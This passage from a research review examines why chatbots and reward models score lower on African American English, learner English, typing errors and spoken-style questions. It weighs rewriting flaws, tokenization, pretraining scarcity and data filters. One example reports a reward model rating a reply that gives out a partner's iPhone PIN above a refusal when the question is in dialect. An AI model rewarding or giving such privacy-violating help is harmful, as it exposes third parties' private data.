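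Rewriting can also make a question easier. One programming problem gives two examples of what the program should return, and the dialect version adds an explanation of each, such as that the answer is False because "ain't none of 'em numbers close enough". Across all the programming problems, both o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better in dialect. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters solved 68.0% of one set of mathematical problems in standard English and 92.0% in dialect. Something in the wording of the instructions, which the speakers also rewrote, is a more likely cause of this gap than a much better understanding of the dialect.

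Yang used an *embedding model*, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared, to check that dialect and standard texts have similar meanings. The check used two collections other than ReDial. In one of them, standard texts with 5% of their characters replaced at random scored as closer to the originals than the dialect texts did. Such a measure is affected by spelling as well as meaning and would probably not detect an extra "more".

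For the best models, a small share of faulty question pairs could produce the gap. GPT-5.5 lost a net total of about 37 questions out of 1,200, or 3.1%. If one rewrite in 25 had changed the correct answer or hidden a necessary detail, those errors alone could account for nearly all of its loss. Nobody has published such an error rate for ReDial, but the explanation is plausible. In *Multi-VALUE*, when speakers of Indian English repaired the questions that rules had converted into their dialect, more than a quarter of that dialect's gap disappeared.

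A study of a different task suggests the opposite. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had a language model translate real tweets into standard English and back into dialect, then asked six models whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. Gemma 3 labeled the dialect and standard versions differently for 15.1% of the tweets. The researchers then kept only tweets for which the model's label was the same after translation into standard English and back, and for which native speakers found the back-translation natural. The disagreement was still 13.4%, so flawed translation explained little of it. But a label for the mood of a tweet depends much less on exact wording than the answer to a math problem does.

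### Dialect versions written by a language model

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used more questions and found larger gaps, but they had a language model write the dialect versions. They took 2,850 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and 1,333 logic questions from another benchmark. Their prompt for the rewriting model listed 11 grammatical features of African American English, with an example of each. They then tested seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo.

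Averaged over the models, the dialect gap was 11.0 points in social science, 10.3 in the humanities, 7.3 in science and technology, and 3.8 on the logic questions. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science but only from 63.8% to 62.0% in logic. The smaller gap in logic suggests that dialect does not mainly interfere with reasoning. Scores may fall more on knowledge questions because these depend on precise terms, which an informal rewrite can make less exact.

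The researchers tested for this by having GPT-4 Turbo translate 100 of the rewritten questions back into standard English. Two people and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the originals and, on average, judged the meaning unchanged in 93.7% of cases. In one of the failures, a question about which statement "is true" was rewritten in dialect with "hold weight", which GPT-4 Turbo translated back as "is significant".

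If the remaining 6.3% is a fair estimate of altered questions, a model that got all of them wrong would lose at most 6.3 points. That could explain most of the gap in science and technology but not the full 11-point gap in social science. The estimate is rough because a capable model can repair a flawed rewrite when translating it back, or add its own error.

Language models may also write the dialect poorly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that their attempts often contain grammatical mistakes and reinforce stereotypes. But in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans generally thought that model-written continuations sounded at least as much like something a Black American might say as the human originals did. They often found more dialect features in the model's text, so the model may exaggerate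 the dialect. Speakers of the dialect rated a sample of Zhou and colleagues' sentences 8.0 out of 10 for realism on average.

For *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite questions from 12 benchmarks, including most of ReDial's sources, in five varieties of English. The results for DeepSeek-V3 show how erratic such comparisons can be. With step-by-step prompting, the model scored 84.1% on mathematical problems in African American English and 90.3% in standard English. On a set of programming problems, it scored 86.5% in African American English and 74.3% in standard English. The researchers had discarded rewrites too similar to the originals, so the dialect questions may not represent the full set. The 12-point advantage for dialect on the programming problems probably reflects the selection or wording of the questions.

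### Simpler explanations and better prompts

Zhou and colleagues also compared the explanations that models gave with their answers. They told the models to write every explanation in standard English, and measured readability with the Flesch score, which is higher for text with shorter sentences and words. All seven models' explanations scored higher when the question was in dialect, by 4.6 to 11.2 points. GPT-4 Turbo's, for example, scored 48.5 for dialect questions and 40.5 for standard ones. The explanations for dialect questions also contained more pronouns, social words and words for positive emotions.

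This could mean that the models inferred something about the writer and adjusted their answers. It could also happen because explanations repeat words from the question, and the dialect versions are more informal. Simpler language isn't necessarily worse, either. A better reason for concern is that every model's answers varied more in dialect when the researchers asked the same questions ten times.

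Changing the prompt reduced the accuracy gap without retraining. The most effective prompt told the model to answer as an experienced educator, recognise different language varieties and treat their grammar as valid. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's dialect score on MMLU from 71.8% to 78.8% and cut the gap from 10.7 points to 4.8. A prompt like this can't teach a model a dialect, so GPT-4 Turbo must already have been able to answer many of the questions it got wrong. This suggests that thin pretraining coverage isn't the only cause. The altered-task explanation fits this result better, because a model that expects unfamiliar wording may interpret an unclear question more charitably.

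## Typing errors, learner English and spoken style

ReDial's questions mix dialect with casual style and a few typing errors. Experiments with other altered text suggest that the effect on chatbots depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar wording. Typing errors usually lower the strongest models' scores only slightly. Imitation learner English lowers the scores of strong and weak models by about the same amount, apparently because the rewriting damaged many of the questions. Vietnamese dialects lower weak models' scores far more than GPT-4o's.

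### Six datasets in 38 varieties

In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) converted six sets of questions into 18 dialects of English and 20 kinds of learner English. They took the dialects' grammatical features from an atlas compiled by 84 linguists. The learner English covered ten first languages, each at a basic and an intermediate level. To find the errors typical of each group, they ran a grammar checker on real learners' essays. They also replaced words and constructions that were too advanced for the level. One language model applied the features to each question in turn, and a second rejected any change it classified as altering the meaning.

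Lee and colleagues report maximum drops in accuracy of 12.5% for dialects and 46.3% for learner English. Both figures are percentage points, averaged over a group of varieties, and both come from WinoGrande. In that dataset, a model reads a sentence with a blank and decides which of two people or things belongs there. The table shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, on five of the datasets. (The dialect results for the sixth, HellaSwag, name a different Gemini model.)

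| Dataset | Standard English | African American English | Average of 18 dialects | Learner English, basic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 90.9 | 89.2 | 88.7 | 76.0 |
| ARC, school science | 97.5 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 81.0 | 81.3 | 79.4 | 73.5 |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 96.1 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 76.5 |
| WinoGrande, filling the blank | 91.1 | 81.0 | 79.4 | 44.8 |

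Random guessing on WinoGrande would score about 50%, so a score of 44.8% suggests that the model often gave no answer the scoring program could read, or that the rewriting changed some of the correct answers. For example, in "Ann bought the car from Beth because _ needed the money", the answer is Beth. One of the learner features drops prepositions, and without "from" the sentence no longer makes clear who sold the car.

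On benchmarks other than WinoGrande, no model lost more than 3.4 points on average across the dialects. These losses are smaller than most of those on ReDial, but the rewriting was also lighter. The dialect rules left more than a third of the GSM8K questions unchanged, whereas they added about three dialect features to each WinoGrande sentence.

Lee and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models are more robust, but their scores support this only weakly. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 3.3 lost 2.7 points on average across the six dialect tests, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary version. OpenAI's o4-mini looks robust mainly because of HellaSwag, where it scored 79.4% in standard English but higher in all 18 dialects, averaging 86.0%. Something probably went wrong in the standard test. On the other five datasets, o4-mini lost 3.7 points on average, slightly more than GPT-4o mini,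 a non-reasoning model.

### Learner English lowers every model's score by about the same amount

Liu, Yang and colleagues applied the basic-level rules to questions for four models, including GPT-5.2, in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (April 2026). They covered eight first languages and also added typing errors at three strengths. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with learner English averaged over the eight languages and typing errors at the highest strength.

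| Model | Standard English | Learner English | Severe typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 77.2 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 75.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 76.9 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

Typing errors lowered the scores of the two small models by about three times as many points as those of the two large ones. Learner English lowered all four models' scores by between 19 and 22 points. GPT-5.2 scored 71.7% on the Arabic version and 87.4% on the French one, while the much older Llama 3.3 had scored 70.2% and 86.1% in the earlier study. The two models' scores were within two points of each other on all eight versions.

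One would expect this if about a fifth of the rewritten questions had lost information that a reader needs. A better model cannot recover a missing fact, so every good model would reach about the same limit. In one published example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert", and Joe later sells "20% this one".

Human checks also suggest that rewriting damaged some questions. When Liu and colleagues compared 360 rewrites with their originals, only 60% to 73% had kept both the overall meaning and the key information, depending on the first language. Lee and colleagues had found that people judged the meaning intact in 83.6% of the changes their checking model accepted. If a question goes through several such changes, the chance that all of them are sound is about 70% for two changes (0.836²) and 58% for three (0.836³), which is close to Liu and colleagues'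 range.

These ratings don't set a firm limit on accuracy. Raters found the content intact in only 63% of texts with severe typing errors, averaged over six benchmarks, yet GPT-5.2 solved 91% of the mathematical problems. A model can often work out a mistyped word because most of its letters usually remain, but a dropped or replaced word may leave no trace. Checking whether strong and weak models fail on the same learner questions would help show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from damage to the questions' content.

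The two kinds of change mostly add up. Liu and colleagues compare the combined loss with the sum of the separate ones:

δ = (Δ_learner + Δ_typing) − Δ_both.

GPT-5.2 lost 25.1 points on the Arabic version, 5.8 with severe typing errors and 32.2 with both. The combined loss was 1.3 points larger than the sum of the separate losses, so δ is −1.3. Across all the GSM8K conditions, the average δ was close to zero. On other benchmarks, the combined loss was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the sum.

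All of these texts are synthetic, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the texts represent real learners' writing. The 46.3-point drop is therefore poor evidence of how badly chatbots serve people who write English as a second language.

### Three grammatical rules

Rule-based rewriting is more useful for finding out which parts of a dialect cause trouble. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote multiple-choice questions in several dialects and found accuracy losses of up to 20%. They then examined the effects of individual grammatical rules. Three explained most of the loss in several dialects:

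- existential "it", as in "It's a man at the door" for "There's a man at the door"
- the zero copula, which leaves out a form of "to be", as in "She a doctor"
- "y'all" for "you".

A reader of standard English can easily misread "it's" when it means "there is", because "it's" seems to refer to something already mentioned. The rule that makes this substitution may also produce unnatural sentences. In *VALUE*, the rule that turned "there is" into "it's" or "dey" had the lowest rate of unanimous approval from speakers.

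The drop in score from "y'all" is harder to explain. The word barely changes the meaning of a question, and the models have surely seen it often, since it is common in informal American writing. The models could be responding differently to writers who use it, or the rule that inserts "y'all" could be putting it where no speaker would.

### Filler words and spoken questions

Spoken style is another example of familiar material that can hurt performance. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, August 2026) compared imitations of typed and spoken input on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using six benchmarks that covered mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions.

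Adding only filler words, as in "Miguel uses 2 pads um, of paper a week", lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and a full conversational rewrite lowered it by 4.6. Removing the fillers from the conversational version didn't help, so its sentence structure must also have lowered accuracy. A rewrite in the style of a prepared talk lowered accuracy about half as much as the conversational one.

The researchers examined 20 mathematical problems that Llama 3.1 solved in their written version but not in their conversational version. None of the failures was an arithmetic error. In 11 cases, the model attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and the task is to find how many plays remain in total on two DVDs already played 356 and 135 times. From the written version, the model correctly calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135)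 = 1,509. From the conversational version, where the facts ran together in one long sentence, it calculated 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

In another three of the 20, the rewrite had changed the meaning. The small language model that wrote the conversational rewrites also checked whether each kept the question's meaning, and it accepted 89% of them. Counting only accepted rewrites reduced the relative loss from 7.4% to 7.0% for conversational style, and from 24.1% to 14.9% for rewrites that compressed the question. Changes in meaning therefore explain much of the loss from compression but probably little of the loss from conversational style.

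The improbability of a question's tokens did not predict whether the models got it wrong. This casts doubt on the matched-noise control used with ReDial, which assumes that equally improbable texts are equally difficult apart from any effect of dialect. The share of the original tokens that remained in the altered question was a better predictor. Across 18 kinds of alteration, it correlated at 0.79 with the change in accuracy. Adding new tokens mattered much less, although it can do harm, as the fillers show.

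Hu and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.1 on altered questions, using its own correct answers to the clean versions as targets. Light tuning didn't help with conversational questions. Heavier tuning raised accuracy on them from 57.2% to 58.3% but lowered it on clean questions from 60.9% to 58.0%. If tuning mismatch were the main cause, the tuning would probably have helped more, but this was small-scale tuning on one model.

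Letting a model reason before answering helped with typing errors but not with conversational style. With reasoning, Qwen3's loss from randomly replaced letters fell from 7.3 points to zero, while its loss from conversational style fell only from 6.4 to 5.5. These results come from 164 problems, so one point is only one or two answers.

### Vietnamese dialects

Rewrites by speakers avoid some of the problems of synthetic text. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people rewrite 400 standard Vietnamese items in six regional dialects for *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, also published in August 2026. They tested GPT-4o and nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters on identifying emotions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and two kinds of reading comprehension.

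Scores fell by 2.82 points on average. The table shows the average loss in each region and how much the rewriting raised perplexity, measured with a small version of Qwen2.5. A ratio of 2 means the dialect text had twice the perplexity of the standard text.

| Region | Perplexity ratio | Average loss, points |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.93 | −0.42 |
| South | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| South-Central | 1.90 | 2.44 |
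| North-Central I | 1.91 | 2.23 |
| North-Central II | 2.73 | 4.73 |
| North-Central III | 3.33 | 6.17 |

Models did slightly better on the Northern rewrites than on the standard originals. This is not very surprising, because standard written Vietnamese is closely associated with the Northern variety and the rewrites were a little more predictable than the originals. The gain is also small for a test with about 100 items per task.

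Most of the Vietnamese loss seems to come from the models rather than the rewriting. Reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites had lost the original meaning and another 21.4% had kept it only partly. Those errors could explain an average loss of 2.82 points, but flawed rewrites should lower GPT-4o's score too. In the hardest dialect, GPT-4o lost only 1.9 points, while the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 10.4. In the learner English results, by contrast, better models lost just as much.

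### Why studies of typing errors disagree

Estimates of how much typing errors lower accuracy vary widely. In June 2026, *At the Edge of Understanding* reported that errors in 5% of the words in MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%, and a small GPT-5 reasoning model from 91.3% to 86.5%. In October 2026, Yu, Xie and colleagues reported in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* that six models lost between 0.9 and 4.0 points when 10% of the words in French questions contained errors.

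The number of errors can't explain the difference, since the French texts had twice as many. Model size can't either, because the French study included models with 4, 8 and up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, though. Across all three French variations, which also included missing apostrophes and accents, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 1.8 points and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 0.7.

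The prompts differed more, because Llama's included solved examples without errors before each question, while those for the French models included none. Yu and colleagues kept errors out of numbers, words that a task asked about and many words that a typing error would turn into other real words. Language models screened every question, people reviewed a sample, and the team replaced only four out of 4,200. The English study protected only numbers, so an error in a technical term could make an MMLU question much harder. But at a rate of 5%, a 40-word question contains only two errors, and most would fall on less important words.

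The English results are also odd, because GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when errors affected 5% of the words but only another 6.1 when they affected 75%. Hu and colleagues found the reverse on other benchmarks, where accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained errors and then fell steeply. On a harder version of MMLU, neighbouring-key typos lowered the scores of their five models, which included Llama 3.1, by only 1.4 points on average.

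A large drop at the first step could mean that something besides typing errors changed between the clean and altered runs. Lee and colleagues tested the same release of GPT-4o mini on MMLU in clean standard English and got 76.3%, which is much closer to its score with 5% errors than to the 82.1% reported for the clean run. The two studies used different prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, the smaller estimates look more reliable.

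Some typing errors also change a text more than others. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested eleven models on Japanese text, which people usually type in Roman letters that software converts into Japanese characters. Swapping two letters of "sanka" (participation) can produce a meaningless mix of characters, and errors like this consistently lowered accuracy. Choosing the wrong word with the same pronunciation, such as "oxidation", which is also pronounced "sanka", had much less effect, presumably because the rest of the question usually makes the intended word clear.

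### Losses that come from scoring

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Yu and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per token of each possible answer and counted the one with the highest average (the lowest perplexity) as the model's choice, without asking the model to write anything. This method rules out failures from refusing to choose or formatting an answer wrongly, but a tiny change in probability can reverse a close decision. In the French study, most of the answers that went from right to wrong were ones where the top two options had already been close.

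When models write their answers, format can affect the score as much as content does. Liu and colleagues limited answers on GSM8K and two other benchmarks to 100 tokens and marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it. Mibayashi and Ohshima limited most of their models to 64 tokens. If altered wording makes a model comment on a typing error or give a longer explanation, it may reach the limit before giving a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

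The same model can look robust or fragile depending on the test. With severe typing errors, GPT-5.2's success rate on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow explicit instructions, fell from 78.4% to 52.9%. On AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares each response with a reference answer, its score fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%. Liu and colleagues point out that typing errors can alter the keywords the IFEval program looks for, so a response that follows the altered instruction will fail the check. The AlpacaFarm judge could also be too lenient, so the true loss may lie between the two.

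Judges can also produce odd results. In *Trans-EnV*, o4-mini's AlpacaFarm score fell from 84.0% in standard English to about 41% in all eight dialects tested, but only to 77–83% in learner English. Learner English was harder than dialect in nearly every other test, so the larger drop more likely reflects a fault in the dialect runs than a special difficulty with dialect.

When Hu and colleagues ran the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong, even though they had set the models to always choose the most probable token. A study that counts changed answers without subtracting this background rate will overstate the effect of wording.

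### Does rarity in pretraining explain the pattern?

The Vietnamese results are the best support here for thin pretraining coverage as an explanation of the losses. Across the six regions, the correlation between the perplexity ratio and the average loss is 0.99. Six regions are not many, and perplexity is only a rough guide to what the pretraining data contained. But the regions fall in the order we would expect if thin coverage caused the losses, and the rewrites were nearly the same length as the originals. This result is compatible with the finding of Hu and colleagues that improbability failed to predict errors on individual questions, because averages over hundreds of questions can reveal a trend that single answers don't show.

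Lee and colleagues make a similar but weaker argument for learner English. They note that Arabic and Turkish make up less of two large web collections than French and Italian do, and that models did worse on English with Arabic or Turkish features. But those shares measure text written in Arabic or Turkish, not English written by speakers of those languages. Spanish is also plentiful online, yet Llama 3.3 scored 71.2% on math problems with Spanish features, about the same as with Turkish ones (70.9%) and far below its score with French ones (86.1%). The differences may mostly reflect how much each set of rules damaged the questions.

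Typing errors also raise perplexity, but they usually reduce the strongest models' performance only slightly. Limited pretraining coverage is therefore a more plausible explanation for difficulty with unfamiliar words and grammar than for difficulty with improbable text in general.

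## Tokenizers, pretraining and reward models: where the dialect gap appears

Accuracy scores show that chatbots do worse on dialect, but not which part of their construction is responsible. Yang ran parallel pairs through the components of open models, from tokenizers to reward models, and found a difference at nearly every stage. Some of these differences support the explanation that pretraining data includes too little dialect, but the most striking one may result from the choice of comparison.

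The first step was to check that the paired texts mean roughly the same thing. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, and each pair was scored by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Questions rewritten by the *Multi-VALUE* rules scored above 0.98 against their originals, and tweets in African American English scored 0.92 against people's translations into standard English. Unrelated texts averaged 0.41, so the scores rule out gross differences in meaning within the pairs.

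### Splitting words into tokens

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of common words and pieces of words. It might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three tokens. In the tweets, African American English averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English.

Longer token sequences probably don't cause the dialect gap, because the gap doesn't grow with the number of tokens. The table compares two of Yang's measurements on *Multi-VALUE* questions with RoBERTa's losses on the same kind of question.

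| Variety | Tokens, compared with standard English | Perplexity ratio | RoBERTa's dialect gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | more | 1.46 | 0.3 |
| African American English | more | 3.13 | 5.2 |
| Indian English | fewer | 3.99 | 5.7 |
| Singapore English | fewer | 4.92 | 13.0 |

Singapore English takes the fewest tokens, probably because its rules drop words, yet it lowered RoBERTa's score the most. Ranking the four varieties by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by score gap. This is consistent with the varieties being scarce in the pretraining data, but rules that change more of a sentence would raise both perplexity and the gap even if scarcity were not the cause.

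Yang also tested the tokenizer directly, using a method from *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The vocabulary includes single letters, so a model can receive "cat" as three tokens instead of one, with no change to its parameters. If splitting dialect words causes the gap, spelling out both versions letter by letter should close it. Among nine instruction-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. In 93% of the pairs, the models were less certain of the next token in the dialect version, with either tokenization.

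The method itself lowers performance. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on 20 benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 kept only 79.4% of its usual performance when it read letter by letter, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 kept 90.8%. The experiment is good evidence that splitting words at the moment of use is not the main problem. But because the models learned from ordinary tokens throughout training, it can't exclude an effect of the tokenizer on what they learned.

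### Higher prediction loss before any tuning

The next measurement used nine *base models*, which have been through pretraining but not instruction or preference tuning. On ReDial, every model had a higher loss for African American English, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and by 0.56 on average. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the average gap corresponds to about 75% higher perplexity (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75). The gap was similar across the three model families and did not disappear in the larger models.

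Thin pretraining coverage predicts such a gap, but part of it could exist even in a model with ample coverage. If Q is the distribution of a writer's text and M is the model's, the expected loss is

H(Q, M) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖M).

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the writing itself, and the divergence KL(Q‖M) measures what the model failed to learn. African American English has no single standard spelling, so one writer may put "gonna" where another puts "gon'" or "gon". Even a perfect model of the dialect couldn't always predict which spelling a writer would use. The experiment doesn't separate H(Q) from KL(Q‖M).

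Memorisation might also contribute to the gap. ReDial's standard questions come from public benchmarks, which the models may have seen in pretraining, while the dialect versions are newer. But in the tweets, the dialect text is the original and the standard text is the later translation, and perplexity was still 2.89 times as high for the dialect. Memorised benchmarks are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

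### Gradients and an unsuitable baseline

Yang's most surprising result concerns how models would learn from the texts. The gradient g(x) of the loss on a text x tells the training program how to change each parameter θ. After a small step of size η, the loss on another text y changes by approximately

ℓ(y; θ − ηg(x)) − ℓ(y; θ) ≈ −η g(x)·g(y).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from x also improves the prediction of y. One would expect this when x and y are two versions of the same problem. Yang computed gradients for the nine base models and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves similarity. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the gradient of a standard ReDial question and the gradients of other texts.

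| Compared with | Similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated standard question | 0.57 |
| The same question, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same question, random characters inserted at a rate of 5% | 0.47 |
| The same question, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same question in African American English | 0.35 |
| The same question, random capital letters | 0.34 |
| The same question, every other letter capitalised | 0.29 |

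The standard and dialect versions of one problem were less alike than two unrelated standard problems. Yang concludes that models find the dialect versions harder to learn from than unrelated standard texts. But the cosine measures how much training on one text helps with another, not how hard either is to learn. A cosine of 0.35 means that training on the standard version would also improve prediction of the dialect version, though probably less than that of another standard question.

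The baseline is also suspiciously high. Every altered copy in the table falls below it, including copies with the same words but different capitalization. Standard ReDial questions share much of their wording. The planning problems repeat the same instruction about ordering constraints, and the programming problems all ask for a function called "python_function". Yang made the formats even more uniform. The speakers who wrote the dialect versions rephrased the instructions as well as the problems, so two unrelated standard questions may have more text in common than a standard question and its dialect version.

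An invented example shows how this could produce the result. Suppose that any two standard questions have a similarity of 0.57, all of it from their shared format because their contents differ. A standard question and its dialect version have the same content, which contributes 0.20, but the dialect version's format is rephrased, so format contributes only 0.15. Their similarity is then 0.35, which is lower than 0.57 even though the model has recognised the shared content perfectly.

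The method comes from *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), which used a more varied baseline of unrelated educational web pages. In the paper's weaker models, translations and capitalised copies were often no more similar to the original than an unrelated page was, but in stronger models they were consistently more similar. Yang's models may be too weak to show this, but the uniform task formats are at least as plausible a reason.

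A better control would compare the dialect version of one problem with the standard version of a different problem of the same type. In the invented example, that similarity would be 0.15, and the matched pair's higher similarity of 0.35 would show that the model recognises shared content. Yang doesn't report this comparison, so the gradients show that the wording of the dialect versions matters a lot to the models, but not that dialect matters more to them than meaning.

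Yang also argues that the divergence is unrelated to problem difficulty, because similarity barely correlated with correct answers when all nine models were pooled (−0.01). But the correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.19 for individual models, so the pooled figure is near zero partly because positive and negative correlations cancelled out.

Low similarity could also help when training on dialect. Kazdan and colleagues studied redundancy, and in their account a text adds little to training if its gradient matches that of a text already in the data. By that measure, a dialect version of a familiar problem is far from a duplicate.

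### Reading the dialect from a model's hidden states

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Yang recorded the activations of nine instruction-tuned models at the point where they answered ReDial questions, and trained probes to tell which version of the question each model had read. On held-out questions, the probes were right at least 99% of the time. When the models read letter by letter, the probes were right between 86.4% and 99.6% of the time.

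So information about the wording is still present when the model answers, and the model would need it to treat writers differently. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses. These probes also may not have detected dialect specifically, because the ReDial rewrites are more casual than the originals. A probe trained to separate formal from casual standard English might do just as well.

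### How much African American English is in pretraining data?

Perplexity is only indirect evidence of what a model was trained on, but Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined pretraining data directly in *Data Caricatures*. They ran the tweet-based dialect model that Sap and colleagues had used for toxicity data on 12 open pretraining corpora, and counted the documents it rated as most likely African American English. These made up 0.12% of Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo models, 0.07% of the widely used C4 and 0.007% of RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%.

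Even these figures overstate how much of the dialect is in the pretraining data. For Deas and colleagues, three native speakers who had studied linguistics examined 1,054 of the flagged C4 texts. They found dialect features in 44.7% of the texts that the dialect model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The annotators judged that 51% of the texts with dialect features in the final version of C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect.

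These rates allow a rough estimate for C4. About 42% of the flagged texts contain the dialect, weighted by the number of documents in each probability range, and a native speaker plausibly wrote 49% of those. If these shares hold for all 280,604 flagged documents, about 58,000 of C4's 365 million documents, or one in 6,300, contain dialect plausibly written by a native speaker. The true number could be higher, since a model built from tweets will miss some dialect in longer documents.

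Much of the remaining text shows only a narrow range of how people use the dialect. At least 12% of the flagged documents in C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how someone would write to a chatbot. The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the dialect texts reinforced stereotypes, though they agreed little on which ones.

Some of the scarcity comes from filtering. C4's makers removed pages containing any word on a list of banned terms, which eliminated about 8% of all documents but 37% of those flagged as African American English. Many newer filters are classifiers that score pages for language, toxicity or quality. Of 16 such filters that Deas and colleagues tested on web pages, 13 were more likely to keep standard English. A classifier's trouble with dialect can therefore affect a chatbot indirectly, by filtering dialect out of the pretraining data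 and leaving the chatbot little of it to learn from.

The size of this effect is uncertain, however. The test used pages that the dialect model rated at 80% or higher, but in C4 the annotators found dialect features in less than a third of such pages. Filters are right to discard some of the others, such as lists of search terms. When the researchers tried the filters on texts of known origin, 11 of the 16 were more likely to keep transcribed conversations in the dialect than tweets or lyrics. Few such transcripts exist online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

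### Reward models as fine-tuned classifiers

Reward models offer a more direct route, because they learn from a limited set of labelled examples, as classifiers do. They are also sensitive to wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the prompts and responses in RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The changes included paraphrases, typing errors and different answer formats. On ordinary chat prompts, the accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3%. When they also trained it to give paraphrases similar scores, the drop shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9, much as RoBERTa's dialect gap shrank after training on dialect.

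In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether African American English causes the same trouble. They removed programming questions from RewardBench and rewrote the other 1,843 items, including both responses, using the grammatical rules from *VALUE* and rules that imitate pronunciation in spelling. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the rewritten items, by 4 points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

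In one case, a reward model scored a refusal higher when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored a response that supplied "1234" higher when the question was reworded in dialect as "What my partner iPhone PIN?" If such errors are common, training a chatbot with the reward model could make it less careful with dialect prompts.

A tuning mismatch is plausible here because the public preference data contain little of the dialect. But a loss of 4 points is not unusual for a reward model scoring altered text. Wu and colleagues' standard model lost about 5 to 12 points from paraphrasing alone, depending on the type of prompt. Mire and colleagues had no matched-noise control, so they can't tell how much of the loss they measured is specific to dialect. They also assumed that the better response stayed better after rewriting.

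The results of their second experiment depended on how the dialect texts were produced. On the rule-based texts, all 17 reward models gave standard responses higher scores than dialect ones, with differences of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, about half of the models gave clearly higher scores to the dialect and only six to the standard English. Those pairs were mostly tweets with no prompt, which is an unusual input for a reward model. The rule-based texts are also unusual, since few people write a chatbot's long, formal answers in phonetic spelling. The models may have been penalising apparent misspellings.

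Even when the prompt was in dialect, every reward model scored standard responses above rule-written dialect ones. Training a chatbot on these scores would push it to reply in standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gives a similar example from finished chat models. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Standard replies aren't necessarily worse, though. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

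### Preferences that change sign

Yang found a much less consistent pattern in ten newer reward models. Each scored the correct answer to a ReDial problem twice, once after the standard question and once after the dialect version. On average, the models scored the answer higher after the standard version for programming problems and after the dialect version for logic and planning problems. These average differences were at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The results also depended on which model the reward model was built from. One built on the base version of Llama 3.1 scored answers 0.41 higher after standard questions, while one from the same developer built on the instruction-tuned version scored them 0.19 higher after dialect questions.

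These results don't contradict Mire and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. In preference tuning, what matters is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose that a dialect prompt x lowers the score of every response by b. The comparison between responses y₁ and y₂ is then

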